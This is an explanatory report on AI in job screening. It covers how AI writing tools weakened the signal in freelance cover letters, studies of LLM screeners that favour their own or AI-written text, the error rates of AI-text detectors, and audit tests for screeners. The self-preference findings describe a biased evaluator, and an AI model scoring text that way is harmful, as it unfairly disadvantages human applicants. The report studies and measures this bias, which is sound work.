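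For *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote two versions of answers to 100 interview questions, one confident and one with hedges such as "I think" and "perhaps", and had seven models score them on a five-point scale. The confident versions averaged 3.28 and the hedged ones 2.61, which is 20% lower. (The paper's abstract gives 25.6%, which is roughly the gap divided by the lower score.) Women hedge more than men in interviews, but only slightly more in one study that the paper cites (22.1 hedges per 1,000 words against 20.3), so the effect on real women's scores is probably much smaller than the gap between the two versions. Kharchenko and colleagues suggest that models pick up a bias against hedging from the human text they train on. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that text from the effect of human feedback.

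How much style counts also depends on the model. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 models which of two answers was better overall and, separately, which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. Excluding two models whose answers depended heavily on the order of presentation, models that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. The study then estimated how much weight each model gave each attribute in its overall choices. These weights were stable for a given model but differed between models. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. The answers came from general chatbot tasks, but if the same holds for applications, an employer that switches models may change how much style counts even if it keeps the same prompt.

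### When style is legitimate evidence

An employer can reasonably object that style is sometimes part of the job. A press officer has to write clearly, and a cover letter is a sample of that work. The same feature can also be good in one job and bad in another. Kharchenko and colleagues note that hedging is valuable in scientific writing, though interviewers often take it as a sign of uncertainty. Cao and colleagues did not find one correct weight for length, because longer answers tended to be preferred in one of their datasets and rejected in another.

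An employer can test whether a feature predicts performance in a given job by checking whether applicants who have it later do the job better than those who don't, when their other evidence is equal. The employer has to hire some people who lack the feature to make this comparison. The people who rate the hires' work should not have seen the applications or the scores, or they may reward the same style again. The applicants compared have to be recent, since writing tools may have changed what the feature implies about an applicant.

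Suppose an employer hires 100 people with clear cover letters and 100 with unclear ones, all with similar experience. If 70 of the first group and 50 of the second do well, the difference is unlikely to be luck, and clear writing deserves some weight for that job. Reliably detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,500 people in each group, more than most employers hire for any one role. If the job clearly requires good writing, a short supervised writing task is more practical, and it shows whether the applicant can write without the tool.

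## Did AI writing tools make applications less informative?

AI writing tools made applications less informative on at least one large freelance platform. After the tools spread, a cover letter that closely matched the job post no longer predicted good work, and employers gave it less weight. Help with spelling and grammar seems to have a different effect, and may even make some applicants easier to judge.

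The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how people can signal their ability by doing something that takes time, effort or money. A tailored letter is evidence of ability only while weaker applicants need more time or effort to write one. A good web developer can quickly see from a job post what the client needs. A poor one takes much longer, so many poor developers send the same generic letter everywhere. An employer can therefore learn something from a tailored letter even if the job involves no writing. A tool that writes tailored letters for anybody in seconds removes that difference in effort.

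### A payoff example

Suppose an interview is worth $60 to every applicant, and a classifier scores letters from 0 to 10. Without special effort, qualified applicants write letters that score 6 and unqualified applicants write letters that score 4. Each extra point takes a qualified applicant $10 worth of time and an unqualified applicant $30 worth.

A cutoff of 5 fails to separate the two groups once applicants know it, because the unqualified ones spend $30 on an extra point to get an interview worth $60. The employer does better with a cutoff of 7, which would cost an unqualified applicant $90 to reach, more than the interview is worth, but costs a qualified one only $10.

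Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models a developer who announces a classifier and people who then change their features, at a cost, to get a better result. The developer tries to choose a classifier that will still be accurate after these changes. Here a higher cutoff achieves that, but every qualified applicant now has to spend $10.

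If a writing tool then cuts the cost to $1 a point for everyone, an unqualified applicant can get a perfect 10 for $6, so no cutoff separates the groups. If half of the applicants are qualified, someone whose letter scores 10 has a 50% chance of being qualified, the same as before the employer read the letter. This is concept drift, because the same letter used to be strong evidence that its writer was qualified.

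If only some applicants have the tool, the score partly measures who has it. At a cutoff of 7, unqualified applicants with the tool pass for $3, and those without it don't try. Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) models this kind of mixture, with people who differ both in the quality an observer cares about and in how easily they can raise their score. As the reward for a high score grows, the score becomes a better measure of who can raise it easily and a worse measure of quality.

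### Letters before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this kind of signalling in about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 small coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored each application letter from 0 to 18 on nine criteria. Five criteria, which counted double, covered tailoring, such as whether the writer had read the details of the post. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. A letter that nearly duplicated another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring.

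Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employers valued high-scoring letters. An increase of one standard deviation in the score raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value these letters, because workers wrote higher-scoring ones when they spent more time on an application, and among workers who were hired, each extra point was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of a five-star rating. The average application took a minute and a half, so even a tool that saved workers little effort could make the letters less informative.

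By the spring of 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase in the score was worth only about $15 to employers. The score also no longer predicted five-star ratings. Its estimated effect was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of half a percentage point per point of score.

Only workers who got the job have ratings, a problem known as selective labels. Galdin and Silbert argue that this makes the link between letters and good work look weaker than it is, because an employer who hires someone despite a poor letter may have another reason to trust them. But employers relied less on letters after ChatGPT, so this bias should have shrunk and doesn't easily explain why the measured link weakened.

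The letters' scores varied more than before, with a standard deviation of 4.6 instead of 3.0, but they no longer helped predict who would do the job well. A vendor that checked only the spread of its scores would not have noticed the problem.

The time a worker spent on an application still predicted a five-star rating about as well as before. But among letters written with Freelancer.com's own AI tool, those that took longer tended to score lower. Galdin and Silbert found the same pattern when they measured the match between letter and post with TF-IDF and with embeddings, both common screening methods. A screener that ranks letters by similarity to the post could therefore favor those that workers had barely edited. The pattern may arise because workers who edited the draft replaced phrases from the job post with details about themselves.

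### The launch of one tool

Galdin and Silbert's comparison spans more than three years, and much else changed in that time, including the average number of applications per job, which rose from 29 to 63. Cui and colleagues examined a shorter period, January to September 2023, around the launch of Freelancer.com's cover-letter generator on April 19. Their data include 5.8 million bids, each with a price and a cover letter, from about 283,000 workers on 114,000 jobs in internet marketing and PHP, a web programming language.

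Freelancer.com did not announce the tool in advance and offered it only to workers on certain paid plans. Employers couldn't see who had access or who had used it. About 65% of the workers with access tried it, and workers used it for 16.8% of all letters.

Cui and colleagues measured the tool's effect on the letters with a difference-in-differences design. They took the change in tailoring among workers with access to the tool and subtracted the change over the same months among workers without it. This removes any fixed difference between the groups and any trend they share. The estimate is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

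There are two reasons to doubt that assumption. OpenAI released GPT-4 only five weeks before the launch, and it may have affected the two groups differently. Cui and colleagues assume that any such difference had settled after a month. The workers with access were also more active, submitting 19 bids per active week compared with 2 for the others.

Access to the tool raised tailoring, measured as the TF-IDF similarity between letter and job post, by 19%. Many workers with access wrote most of their letters without the tool, so the estimated effect of using it was much larger, at 161%. The increase from access remains statistically significant even if the groups' trends diverged after the launch by up to 38% more than the largest divergence before it. Workers with access also seemed to get about 5% more callbacks, but a modest difference in trends could explain that, so it is uncertain whether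 the tool helped the people who used it.

The 52% fall in the link between tailoring and callbacks comes from a simpler comparison of all bids before and after the launch. Before the launch, a letter one standard deviation more tailored had a callback rate about 0.5 percentage points higher, when the average rate was about 7%. After the launch, the advantage shrank to about 0.24 points for callbacks and disappeared for job offers. This comparison has no control group, so GPT-4 or another event that spring may account for part of the fall.

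The details suggest that employers were reacting to AI-written letters. The link weakened in the first month. It weakened by 51% among employers who had hired on the platform before the launch and by about 29% among the rest, possibly because experienced employers could see that the letters had changed. It also weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters. Some workers who didn't use the tool probably used ChatGPT, but those who tailored their letters by hand probably lost part of the benefit too.

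Employers instead gave workers' reputation scores 22% more weight in callback decisions, which favors established workers over newcomers.

Cui and colleagues detected no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project, and no change in average bids or winning bids. These results suggest that the volume of hiring held up, but they don't show that employers hired equally good people. The data end five months after the launch. Employers elsewhere may also have no comparable reputation score to use instead.

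### What a classifier trained before the launch would do

The human employers on Freelancer.com began to discount tailored letters within a month. A classifier trained on their decisions from early 2023 would have kept the old weights until someone retrained it.

Cui and colleagues estimate that using the tool raised a letter's similarity to the job post by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On their estimates, a classifier with the old weights would add 0.65 percentage points to that applicant's predicted chance of a callback, when the employers' new behavior justifies only 0.31. The difference is small, but a job in this sample drew 51 bids on average, so it could decide who makes a short list. The classifier would also give too little weight to reputation, so the people it wrongly rejected would tend to be workers with good records and plain letters.

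Retraining on the employers' later decisions would correct these weights, because the employers had changed their minds. If the classifier had been making the decisions, retraining it on its own selections would preserve the mistake.

This calculation is based on human decisions because neither study tested a screening classifier. An LLM screener has no weights learned from 2023 callbacks to correct, but it can make the same mistake if its rubric awards points for tailoring. Any preference it may have for AI-written text is a separate problem.

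### How Galdin and Silbert arrived at 19%

Galdin and Silbert simulated hiring with letters that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often, than they did when letters were informative. Nobody observed these changes in actual hiring.

The simulation uses a model in which more capable workers find it easier to put effort into an application. Each worker chooses a bid and a level of effort. Employers see the bid, the letter and the worker's profile, but not the effort. Galdin and Silbert fitted this model to data from before ChatGPT and used each worker's bid and effort to infer their ability and their cost of doing the job. They did not fit it to later data because the method requires letters to work as signals. They then simulated the same market without letters, so workers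 could compete only on price and profile.

Able workers are hired less often in the simulation for two reasons. Profile details such as reputation and country explain only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability, so employers have little other information to judge it by. More able workers also tend to have slightly higher costs, so they find it harder to compete on price.

The 19% figure is probably too high for what had happened by 2024. The simulation removes all the information from letters, but employers in 2024 still valued them more than half as much as before. The model also infers ability partly from effort, so a good programmer who hates writing applications would count as less able.

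In the simulation, the share of jobs that end in a hire falls only from 40.9% to 40.2%, even though employers choose noticeably weaker workers. So the stable hiring totals that Cui and colleagues found for 2023 don't rule out a large change in who got the work. But the average winning bid falls by 5% in the simulation, and Cui and colleagues saw no such fall. This suggests that the actual market had lost less information by September 2023 than the simulated one.

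### An experiment with known expertise

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) avoided the problem of selective labels by running experiments in hiring and start-up investing. Job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors then judged the writers' expertise, and the researchers compared these judgments with the writers' actual experience.

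Access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. The pitches got better on average but also more alike. Evaluators' demand for costlier information, such as background checks and market research, rose by 6% to 9%.

In Cowgill and colleagues' model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, expertise, boost from AI and random noise. An evaluator who sees only the pitch makes an average squared error of

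(1 − ρ²)σ²

where σ² is the variance of expertise among the writers and ρ is the correlation between expertise and pitch quality. If ρ fell from 0.60 to 0.55, for example, the error would rise by 9%.

Whether ρ falls depends on whose pitches AI improves and by how much. If AI improved every pitch by the same amount, an evaluator who knew this could subtract the improvement and lose no information. If the improvement varies for reasons unrelated to expertise, it adds noise. If AI mostly helps non-experts, it usually narrows the gap that evaluators rely on. But if it helps experts much more than non-experts, evaluators can tell them apart more easily.

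Across all writers, ChatGPT seemed to help non-experts slightly more than experts, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.072). Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts significantly more than non-experts, and evaluators judged these writers more accurately when the writers had access to it. Poor English had probably been hiding what the experts knew.

This study provides the most direct evidence on screening errors, but it measures expertise by past experience, which does not guarantee good job performance. The evaluators were people, so the size of the effect could be quite different for a classifier.

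### Help that removes a penalty

The result for non-English-speaking countries supports the opposing view, that writing tools make applications more informative. On this view, a résumé is meant mainly to convey facts, and clumsy writing obscures them. An employer who rejects a good engineer over spelling mistakes has penalized something irrelevant, and a tool that corrects the mistakes makes the engineer's qualifications easier to see.

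van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, tested this on a large online labor market in June and July 2021, before ChatGPT. The experiment randomly gave half of 480,948 new jobseekers a writing checker when they created their profiles, which served as their résumés. The checker underlined errors and suggested corrections to spelling, grammar and style. The main analysis covers the 194,700 people who completed a profile and got the platform's approval. About 82% of them came from outside English-speaking countries, so the results probably say most about second-language writers.

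Jobseekers with the checker were 8% more likely to get a job (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). They didn't send more applications or ask for higher pay, so employers were probably responding to their better-written profiles. Employers gave workers with the checker an average rating of 8.84 out of 10, compared with 8.835 for those without it. These ratings don't suggest that employers were disappointed with the extra people they hired, as they should have been if the mistakes had been a useful sign of poor work.

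This comparison may not be very sensitive, because with 8% more hires, only about one in 14 people hired from the group with the checker would not have been hired without it. The confidence interval for that group's average rating starts at 8.74, so the extra hires could have averaged about 7.5 if everyone else's ratings stayed the same. Van Inwegen and colleagues are more optimistic, and calculate that they would probably have detected a difference if the extra hires had been 0.2 standard deviations worse. There is no sign in the ratings that the checker misled employers.

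The experiment also can't show whether the total number of wrongful rejections fell. Some of the extra jobs that people with the checker got may otherwise have gone to equally good people without it, and van Inwegen and colleagues did not measure this.

These results are compatible with the findings from Freelancer.com, because a checker corrects what an applicant has written, while a letter generator also supplies the tailoring. Galdin and Silbert found that employers before ChatGPT paid for tailoring but put no detectable value on the general qualities, including clear English. On that platform, then, correcting an applicant's grammar would have removed little information that employers used, but generating the tailored parts of the letter removed something they relied on.

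Applicants now often use the same AI tool to correct their language and to tailor their letters to the posting. An employer that successfully banned it might make tailored letters informative again, but would also bring back the penalty for second-language writers. If the employer allows the tool, a screener should give less weight to how closely a letter matches the posting and more to things that are harder to fake, such as a record of completed work. That is difficult with graduates and other first-time applicants, who have little or no record.

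## Do screening models reward or punish AI-written text?

LLM screeners tend to reward AI-written text. The reward is large when the model is given only the AI-written passage, and much smaller when it is also given the applicant's CV. But an employer can also reject applications flagged by an AI-text detector, in which case applicants can lose an interview because they used AI to help them write.

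### Summaries written by the screener's own model

Self-preference is a language model's tendency to score its own text above comparable text from other writers. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested for it with 2,245 real résumés from 24 occupations, all written before language models were in wide use. They changed only the executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. Each of nine models read every résumé without its summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. The model then compared its own summary with the applicant's, presented in random order, and chose the stronger candidate without seeing the rest of the résumé or a job description.

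Eight of the nine models chose their own summaries more often than the applicants', by 26 to 98 percentage points.

A model might choose its own summary simply because it is better written, so Xu, Li and Jiang controlled for quality in two ways. The first was a regression that included the length, tone and grammar of each summary and its similarity to the rest of the résumé. The regression estimates β, the log-odds that a model chooses its own summary when these measures are equal. The bias is the chance that it chooses its own summary minus the chance that it chooses the other:

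e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β)

For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of its own summary, so it chose its own 91% of the time and the applicant's 9%, a bias of 82 points. For the five largest models, the bias ranged from 67 to 82 points, so they chose their own summaries 83% to 91% of the time. Smaller models had less bias. Mistral-7B's was 28 points, and the smallest model tested had none.

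For the second control, people judged pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. The three models in this test tended to choose their own summary even when the judges preferred the applicant's. The test was small, with three judges for each model and 30 pairs per judge.

Another possible explanation is that the AI summaries often contained more facts, and neither control fully accounts for this. One applicant had written about wanting a customer-service job that would suit a "friendly and outgoing attitude". GPT-4o's version mentioned a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in English and Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. A recruiter who saw only the two summaries could reasonably prefer GPT-4o's, but one who had the whole résumé would find the same facts whichever summary was at the top. The regression captures part of this difference, because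 a summary that includes more facts from the résumé also resembles the résumé more, but it doesn't measure how useful those facts are.

Xu, Li and Jiang therefore ran a second version in which each model polished the applicant's own summary, with instructions not to add or remove anything. Their regression estimates imply a bias of 47 to 69 points for the same five models. GPT-4o's bias fell from 82 to 49 points, but the model still chose the polished version about three times out of four. Extra facts probably explain a good part of the original result, and wording seems to explain much of the rest.

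### Its own text, or any AI text?

When two models in the polishing experiment compared their summaries, they mostly favored the same one, which would not happen if each simply preferred its own writing. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3-70B both favored LLaMA's version, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both favored DeepSeek's, by margins of 21 to 33 points. The exception was LLaMA and DeepSeek, which each favored their own version over the other's by less than 10 points.

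Most of the advantage over human writers therefore seems to come from the models' shared preference for AI prose. An applicant could probably get much of that advantage by using any capable model, without guessing which one the employer uses. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because no model compared an applicant's summary with one written by a different model.

### From summaries to shortlists

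Xu, Li and Jiang also simulated shortlisting. In each run they entered five candidates twice each, once with the applicant's summary and once with the screener's version. The screener chose four of the ten. Depending on the occupation, the AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The gain was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in those such as agriculture.

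The paper doesn't make clear whether these percentages are relative increases or gaps in percentage points. If they are relative increases, the AI versions filled about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places, compared with 2 under an unbiased screener. If they are gaps in percentage points, the effect is larger.

Either way, the figures probably overstate the effect for whole applications. The screener again received only the summaries, and was prompted to pick the best fit for "the role" without a description of it. Each candidate appeared in both groups, so the groups had the same qualifications and could differ only in their summaries. Real applicants differ in experience, and a screener given that information would probably rely less on style.

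Two remedies reduced the bias. Telling the model not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the text lowered the bias from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o, from 79 to 30 for LLaMA-3.3-70B and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. A majority vote among the large model and two small ones worked better, reducing the bias to 23 to 30 points.

The vote is less impressive than it looks because the two small models had little preference for either version, so their votes were close to random. Two random votes agree half of the time, and when they do, they decide the result regardless of the large model's vote. This halves any preference the large model has, including a justified preference for a better-qualified candidate. Xu, Li and Jiang measured only the bias, so it is unclear whether the panel could still tell strong candidates from weak ones.

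### Cover letters with and without the CV

A later study shows how much the effect shrinks when the model has more to read. For *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) chose ten real job advertisements and 50 real CVs for each. Of each 50, 25 closely matched the advertisement and 25 matched it moderately, as measured by cosine similarity. Eleven models each wrote a letter of 350 to 400 words for every candidate, for a total of 5,500 letters. Nine of the models run on a provider's servers, and the other two are small enough to run for free on an applicant's laptop.

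The nine hosted models also scored every candidate from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone and the two together, and repeated each evaluation four times. That makes 18,000 evaluations of CVs alone and 198,000 for each of the two conditions with letters, or 414,000 in total.

The main measure is the preference gap. For evaluator e and writer w, it is

Δ(e, w) = average of (e's score with w's letter − e's average score for the same candidate across all eleven writers)

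where the outer average covers all candidates and jobs. If an evaluator gives a candidate's eleven letters an average of 6.0 and gives Gemini's letter 6.5, that candidate adds +0.5 to the average for Gemini. Because the comparison is always between letters for the same person, differences in qualifications cancel out.

When evaluators saw only the letter, the average gap ranged from +0.45 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to −0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two laptop models. When they also saw the CV, the highest average gap was only +0.12. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from +0.44 to −0.05, so an applicant who chose it for its persuasive letters would have gained nothing. The two laptop models had the lowest average gaps in both conditions.

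By comparison, stronger candidates scored 2.12 points higher than weaker ones when evaluators had both the CV and the letter. That gap is about 18 times the largest average difference between a writer and the mean. The gap was almost as large, at 1.89 points, when evaluators had only the letters, but both groups scored much higher on their letters than on their CVs. Weaker candidates averaged 4.16 on their letters, almost as high as stronger candidates' average on their CVs (4.20).

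With the CV available, DeepSeek V4 Flash still showed a weaker form of self-preference, scoring candidates 0.22 points above its average when it had written their letters. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such preference. These numbers are much smaller than those for the summaries, but the two studies measure different things. A model choosing between two summaries of the same person can prefer one 91% of the time even if it would score them almost equally.

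The CV didn't make every evaluator more neutral. Pagan and colleagues ranked the eleven letters for each candidate by score and added up how far each writer's average rank was from the middle. The total is 0 for a neutral evaluator and 30 for one that always ranks the writers in the same order. With the CV included, the total for Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 11.2 to 6.3, the lowest of the nine, while the total for DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 10.7 to 14.9. An employer choosing the more neutral of these two from letters alone would have picked DeepSeek, which was the less neutral one with the CV included.

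### How many stronger candidates lose their places

A small difference in scores can still matter to a candidate close to the cutoff. To measure this, Pagan and colleagues used each evaluator's CV scores to rank the 50 candidates for each job, and called the top 25 stronger and the other 25 weaker. They then gave the stronger candidates letters written by one model and the weaker candidates letters written by another, and counted how many weaker candidates moved into the top 25.

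Weaker candidates displaced stronger ones even when the same model wrote everyone's letters. They took about 8% of the 25 places, or two, because many candidates had similar scores and adding any letter could reorder them. In the worst pairing, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the stronger candidates' letters and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the weaker candidates' letters. This displaced a further 7.3% of the stronger candidates, or 1.8 out of 25. In that pairing, roughly four candidates per job were displaced in total, about half of them because of the choice of model.

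The 1.8 is an average across evaluators. With GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator, the worst pairings displaced 3.2 more people than the baseline. These pairings have every strong candidate using the weakest writing model and every weak candidate using one of the best, which would not happen in a real applicant pool. In a mixed pool, some strong candidates would gain from their choice of model and others would lose, so fewer people would probably be displaced.

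### Why evaluators prefer some letters

Pagan and colleagues then asked which features of the letters the evaluators rewarded. For each evaluator, they fitted a ridge regression of the letter-only scores on 19 features, such as word count, readability and emotional tone. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, which keeps the estimates stable when features overlap, as sentence count and word count do. The features were on a common scale, so their coefficients can be compared directly.

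Similarity to the job advertisement had the largest average coefficient, at 0.83. Readability came second at 0.30, and all nine evaluators penalized letters with more paragraphs. GPT-4o-mini wrote letters that were 0.59 standard deviations closer to the advertisement than average. Multiplying 0.59 by 0.83 gives about 0.49 points, enough to account for the model's whole 0.44-point advantage in the letter-only condition.

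The similarity coefficient probably overstates the effect of wording, because the regression covers letters for different candidates, and a letter for someone who has done the job before will resemble the advertisement more. Without the CV, an evaluator may treat that resemblance as evidence of experience, and would sometimes be right to do so. On Freelancer.com, though, this resemblance stopped predicting good work once AI tools spread.

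A further check tested whether the writer's identity affects scores in ways that the text features miss. With both documents available, the job, the evaluator's strictness and its score for the CV explained 90.6% of the variation in scores. Adding the writer's identity raised this to 91.1%, while adding the text features instead raised it to 91.0%. The features therefore explain nearly as much as the writer's identity, which suggests that an employer could monitor this bias by measuring ordinary properties of the text.

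Pagan and colleagues list several limitations. The candidates never applied for these jobs, so the letters may differ from those of real applicants. Even the stronger candidates' CVs averaged about 4 out of 10, below the study's standard for a strong match, and no recruiter checked who was actually qualified. Both laptop models are probably much smaller than the hosted ones, so the study can't separate the effect of size from that of free access. The ranking of models will change as providers release new versions.

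The study also included no letters written by people. Pagan and colleagues expect applicants who don't use AI to face a larger disadvantage than they measured, and cite the experiment on résumé summaries. They report its 67–82% as the share of times that models chose their own text, but it is the gap between two shares. Their expectation may be correct, but the models in that experiment saw only the summaries, and the gap could shrink as much as the gap between writers did once models also see the CV. Nobody has yet settled this by testing whole applications written by people and by AI.

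### Detectors as screening classifiers

A detector of AI-written text becomes a screening classifier when an employer uses it to decide which applications to read. Because it estimates only who wrote a text, and not whether the applicant is qualified, even a perfect detector would lead the employer to wrongly reject good applicants who used AI to write their letters.

Detectors also face distribution shift. Developers train them on examples by known people and models, and the inputs change whenever applicants adopt a new model or employers use the detectors on a new kind of document.

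Commercial AI-text detectors appear to be unreliable on résumés. In *Corpus and Baselines for Distinguishing Authentic, AI-Generated, and AI-Enhanced Resumes*, Loizidou, Sharma and colleagues (2026) assembled 420 résumés for five IT job descriptions. A third were written by people, a third by AI, and a third by people and then improved by AI. The best classifier they trained on this collection used word frequencies and features of style, and it put 95.3% of résumés in the right group. The commercial detector Originality classified 55.7% correctly and another, Writer, 25.0%, while random guessing would get 33%.

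Originality recognized only 71 of the 140 résumés written without AI as human-written. If it labelled the other 69 as AI-generated or AI-enhanced, it wrongly flagged 49% of the résumés written without AI. Short, formulaic phrases may partly explain this. *Unmasking Fake Careers*, a study of machine-generated career histories, likewise found that existing detectors did poorly on structured career data.

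The 95.3% result doesn't solve the problem for employers because it comes from a small collection with only five job descriptions in one sector, and the classifier may have learned patterns specific to the models that generated the AI résumés. Loizidou and colleagues found that those résumés had shorter, more uniform sentences and fewer contractions. A new model or a different prompt could change those patterns, and people can write that way too.

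### Who gets a false accusation

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on English-test essays by Chinese students. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), the detectors wrongly labelled a large proportion of these essays as AI-generated but rarely mislabelled native speakers' texts. An employer that used such a detector would have rejected many second-language applicants for their limited vocabulary.

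The leading detectors now make far fewer mistakes on text that people wrote without AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) measured false positives on web pages from a control period. The commercial detector Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 pages, while an open detector flagged 1,593, or 7.9%. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* also found near-zero error rates for Pangram, and found that three commercial detectors, including Originality, outperformed an open-source one. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, although a sample of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%.

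General-purpose models can now do the same job. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that they had near-zero false-positive rates on 9,687 human-written English documents. The rates were somewhat higher on newer text.

The evidence closest to job applications comes from university admissions. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested the AI detectors Pangram and GPTZero on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". When the label "mixed" also counted as AI use, the false-positive rate rose a lot for Pangram and somewhat for GPTZero. An employer's choice of which labels to act on can therefore matter as much as its choice of detector.

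Detectors flag text much more often after AI has lightly edited it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested the same two detectors on research abstracts from 2013–15 and found no false positives. It then had AI lightly edit abstracts from that period and from 2023–25. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the edited versions, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. These flags are correct if an employer wants to know whether applicants used AI at all, but they are false positives if it allows AI grammar correction and wants to reject only applicants who had AI write the letter.

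Second-language writers may still face a higher risk because they have more to gain from correction. Even human editing can change a detector's score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 13 detectors' scores for 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Editing raised the AI scores from some detectors and lowered those from others, and the changes were large enough to matter in practice for 7 of the 13. The result shows that these scores depend partly on style, but not how many writers would cross a detector's threshold.

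An employer can measure a detector's false positives by running it on applications from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as the admissions study did. It can't use this year's applications, because it doesn't know who used AI. The older applications contain no ChatGPT edits, so the employer would also need to have AI correct some of them and run the detector on the corrected versions.

### A worked example of false accusations

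Suppose an employer receives 1,000 cover letters. It lets applicants use AI to correct their language but rejects letters that AI wrote. Its detector catches 90% of AI-written letters, and the vendor promises a false-positive rate of 1%.

If 100 of the letters are AI-written, the employer expects 90 correct flags and 9 false ones, so about 9% of the people it accuses wrote their own letters. This share depends heavily on how common AI-written letters are. If only 10 were AI-written, the same error rates would produce 9 correct flags and about 10 false ones.

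Now suppose the vendor measured its 1% on text without AI editing, and 400 of the 900 permitted letters have AI corrections. The detector flags 40% of those 400, near the lower end of the rates for edited abstracts.

| Who wrote the letter | Letters | Share flagged | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| The applicant, with AI corrections | 400 | 40% | 160 |
| The applicant alone | 500 | 1% | 5 |
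| Total | 1,000 | | 255 |

Of the 255 people flagged, 165 followed the rule, so 65% of the accusations are false. The vendor's figure can mislead the employer even if it is accurate, because it covers only half of the applicants. If one applicant in five is qualified in each group, rejecting everyone flagged would exclude 51 qualified people, 33 of whom used AI only as the employer allowed or not at all.

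## How can an auditor tell whether a screener reads evidence or presentation?

An auditor can edit applications and see how the scores change. A score should move when an edit changes the applicant's qualifications, and stay about the same when it changes only the wording or layout. An audit needs both tests, the first for validity and the second for stability, because a bad screener can pass either one alone.

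The validity test uses pairs of candidates in which one is known to be better. If s(i) is the better candidate's score and s(j) is the other's, then over N pairs

validity = (number of pairs with s(i) > s(j)) / N

For the stability test, the auditor records the result of each comparison, D(i, j), which is +1 if the first candidate scores higher, −1 if the second does and 0 for a tie. The auditor then rewrites the résumés without changing the facts and compares the scores again. Over M comparisons

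flip rate = (number of comparisons with D after rewriting ≠ D before) / M

Suppose an employer needs an accountant. Maria and Tom have the same degree and the same bookkeeping experience, but Maria has also prepared annual accounts, which the job requires. The auditor writes two résumés for each candidate, one plain and one polished, with the same facts in both. Four invented screeners score the résumés as follows.

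| Screener | Maria, plain | Tom, plain | Maria, polished | Tom, polished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the evidence | 75 | 65 | 75 | 65 |
| Gives everyone 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Reacts erratically to wording | 75 | 65 | 68 | 72 |
| Adds 15 points for polish | 75 | 65 | 90 | 80 |

The screener that gives everyone 70 has a perfect flip rate of zero, but it never scores Maria above Tom. The erratic screener passes a validity test on the plain résumés but scores Tom above Maria when both résumés are polished.

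The screener that adds 15 points for polish is harder to detect. It scores Maria above Tom when both résumés are plain or both are polished, so it has perfect validity and a flip rate of zero. But Tom's polished résumé scores 80 and Maria's plain one scores 75. To find this fault, the auditor has to rewrite one résumé and leave the other unchanged.

### Both tests on the same candidates

Chen and Xiao, whose result on scrambled text came up earlier, ran both tests on 102 synthetic candidates. They took the requirements of 17 occupations from O*NET, an American database of job skills and tasks. For each occupation they created two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates, which makes 15 possible pairs. In 12 of those pairs the candidates come from different levels, so one is known to be better qualified.

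They then produced five versions of each résumé: ordinary bullet points, a padded version, paragraphs instead of bullets, AI-polished prose, and text with simulated extraction errors. If a rewrite accidentally changed the facts, a different score might be correct, so the automatic check looked for missing facts, skills the candidate didn't have, and text that revealed the candidate's level. It passed 505 of the 510 versions. The check would probably miss subtler changes, such as "helped with" becoming "led".

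The best of the six language models, Llama-3.1-8B, had a validity of 0.781, so it scored the better candidate higher in 78% of pairs. Its flip rate was 29.6%. Mistral-7B had a validity of 0.644 and a flip rate of 41.4%.

Flips include changes to or from a tie as well as reversals. Chen and Xiao also report Kendall's τ, which for rankings without ties is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If every flip were a reversal, τ would be about 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. Their average for this model is 0.755, so most flips probably involved a tie.

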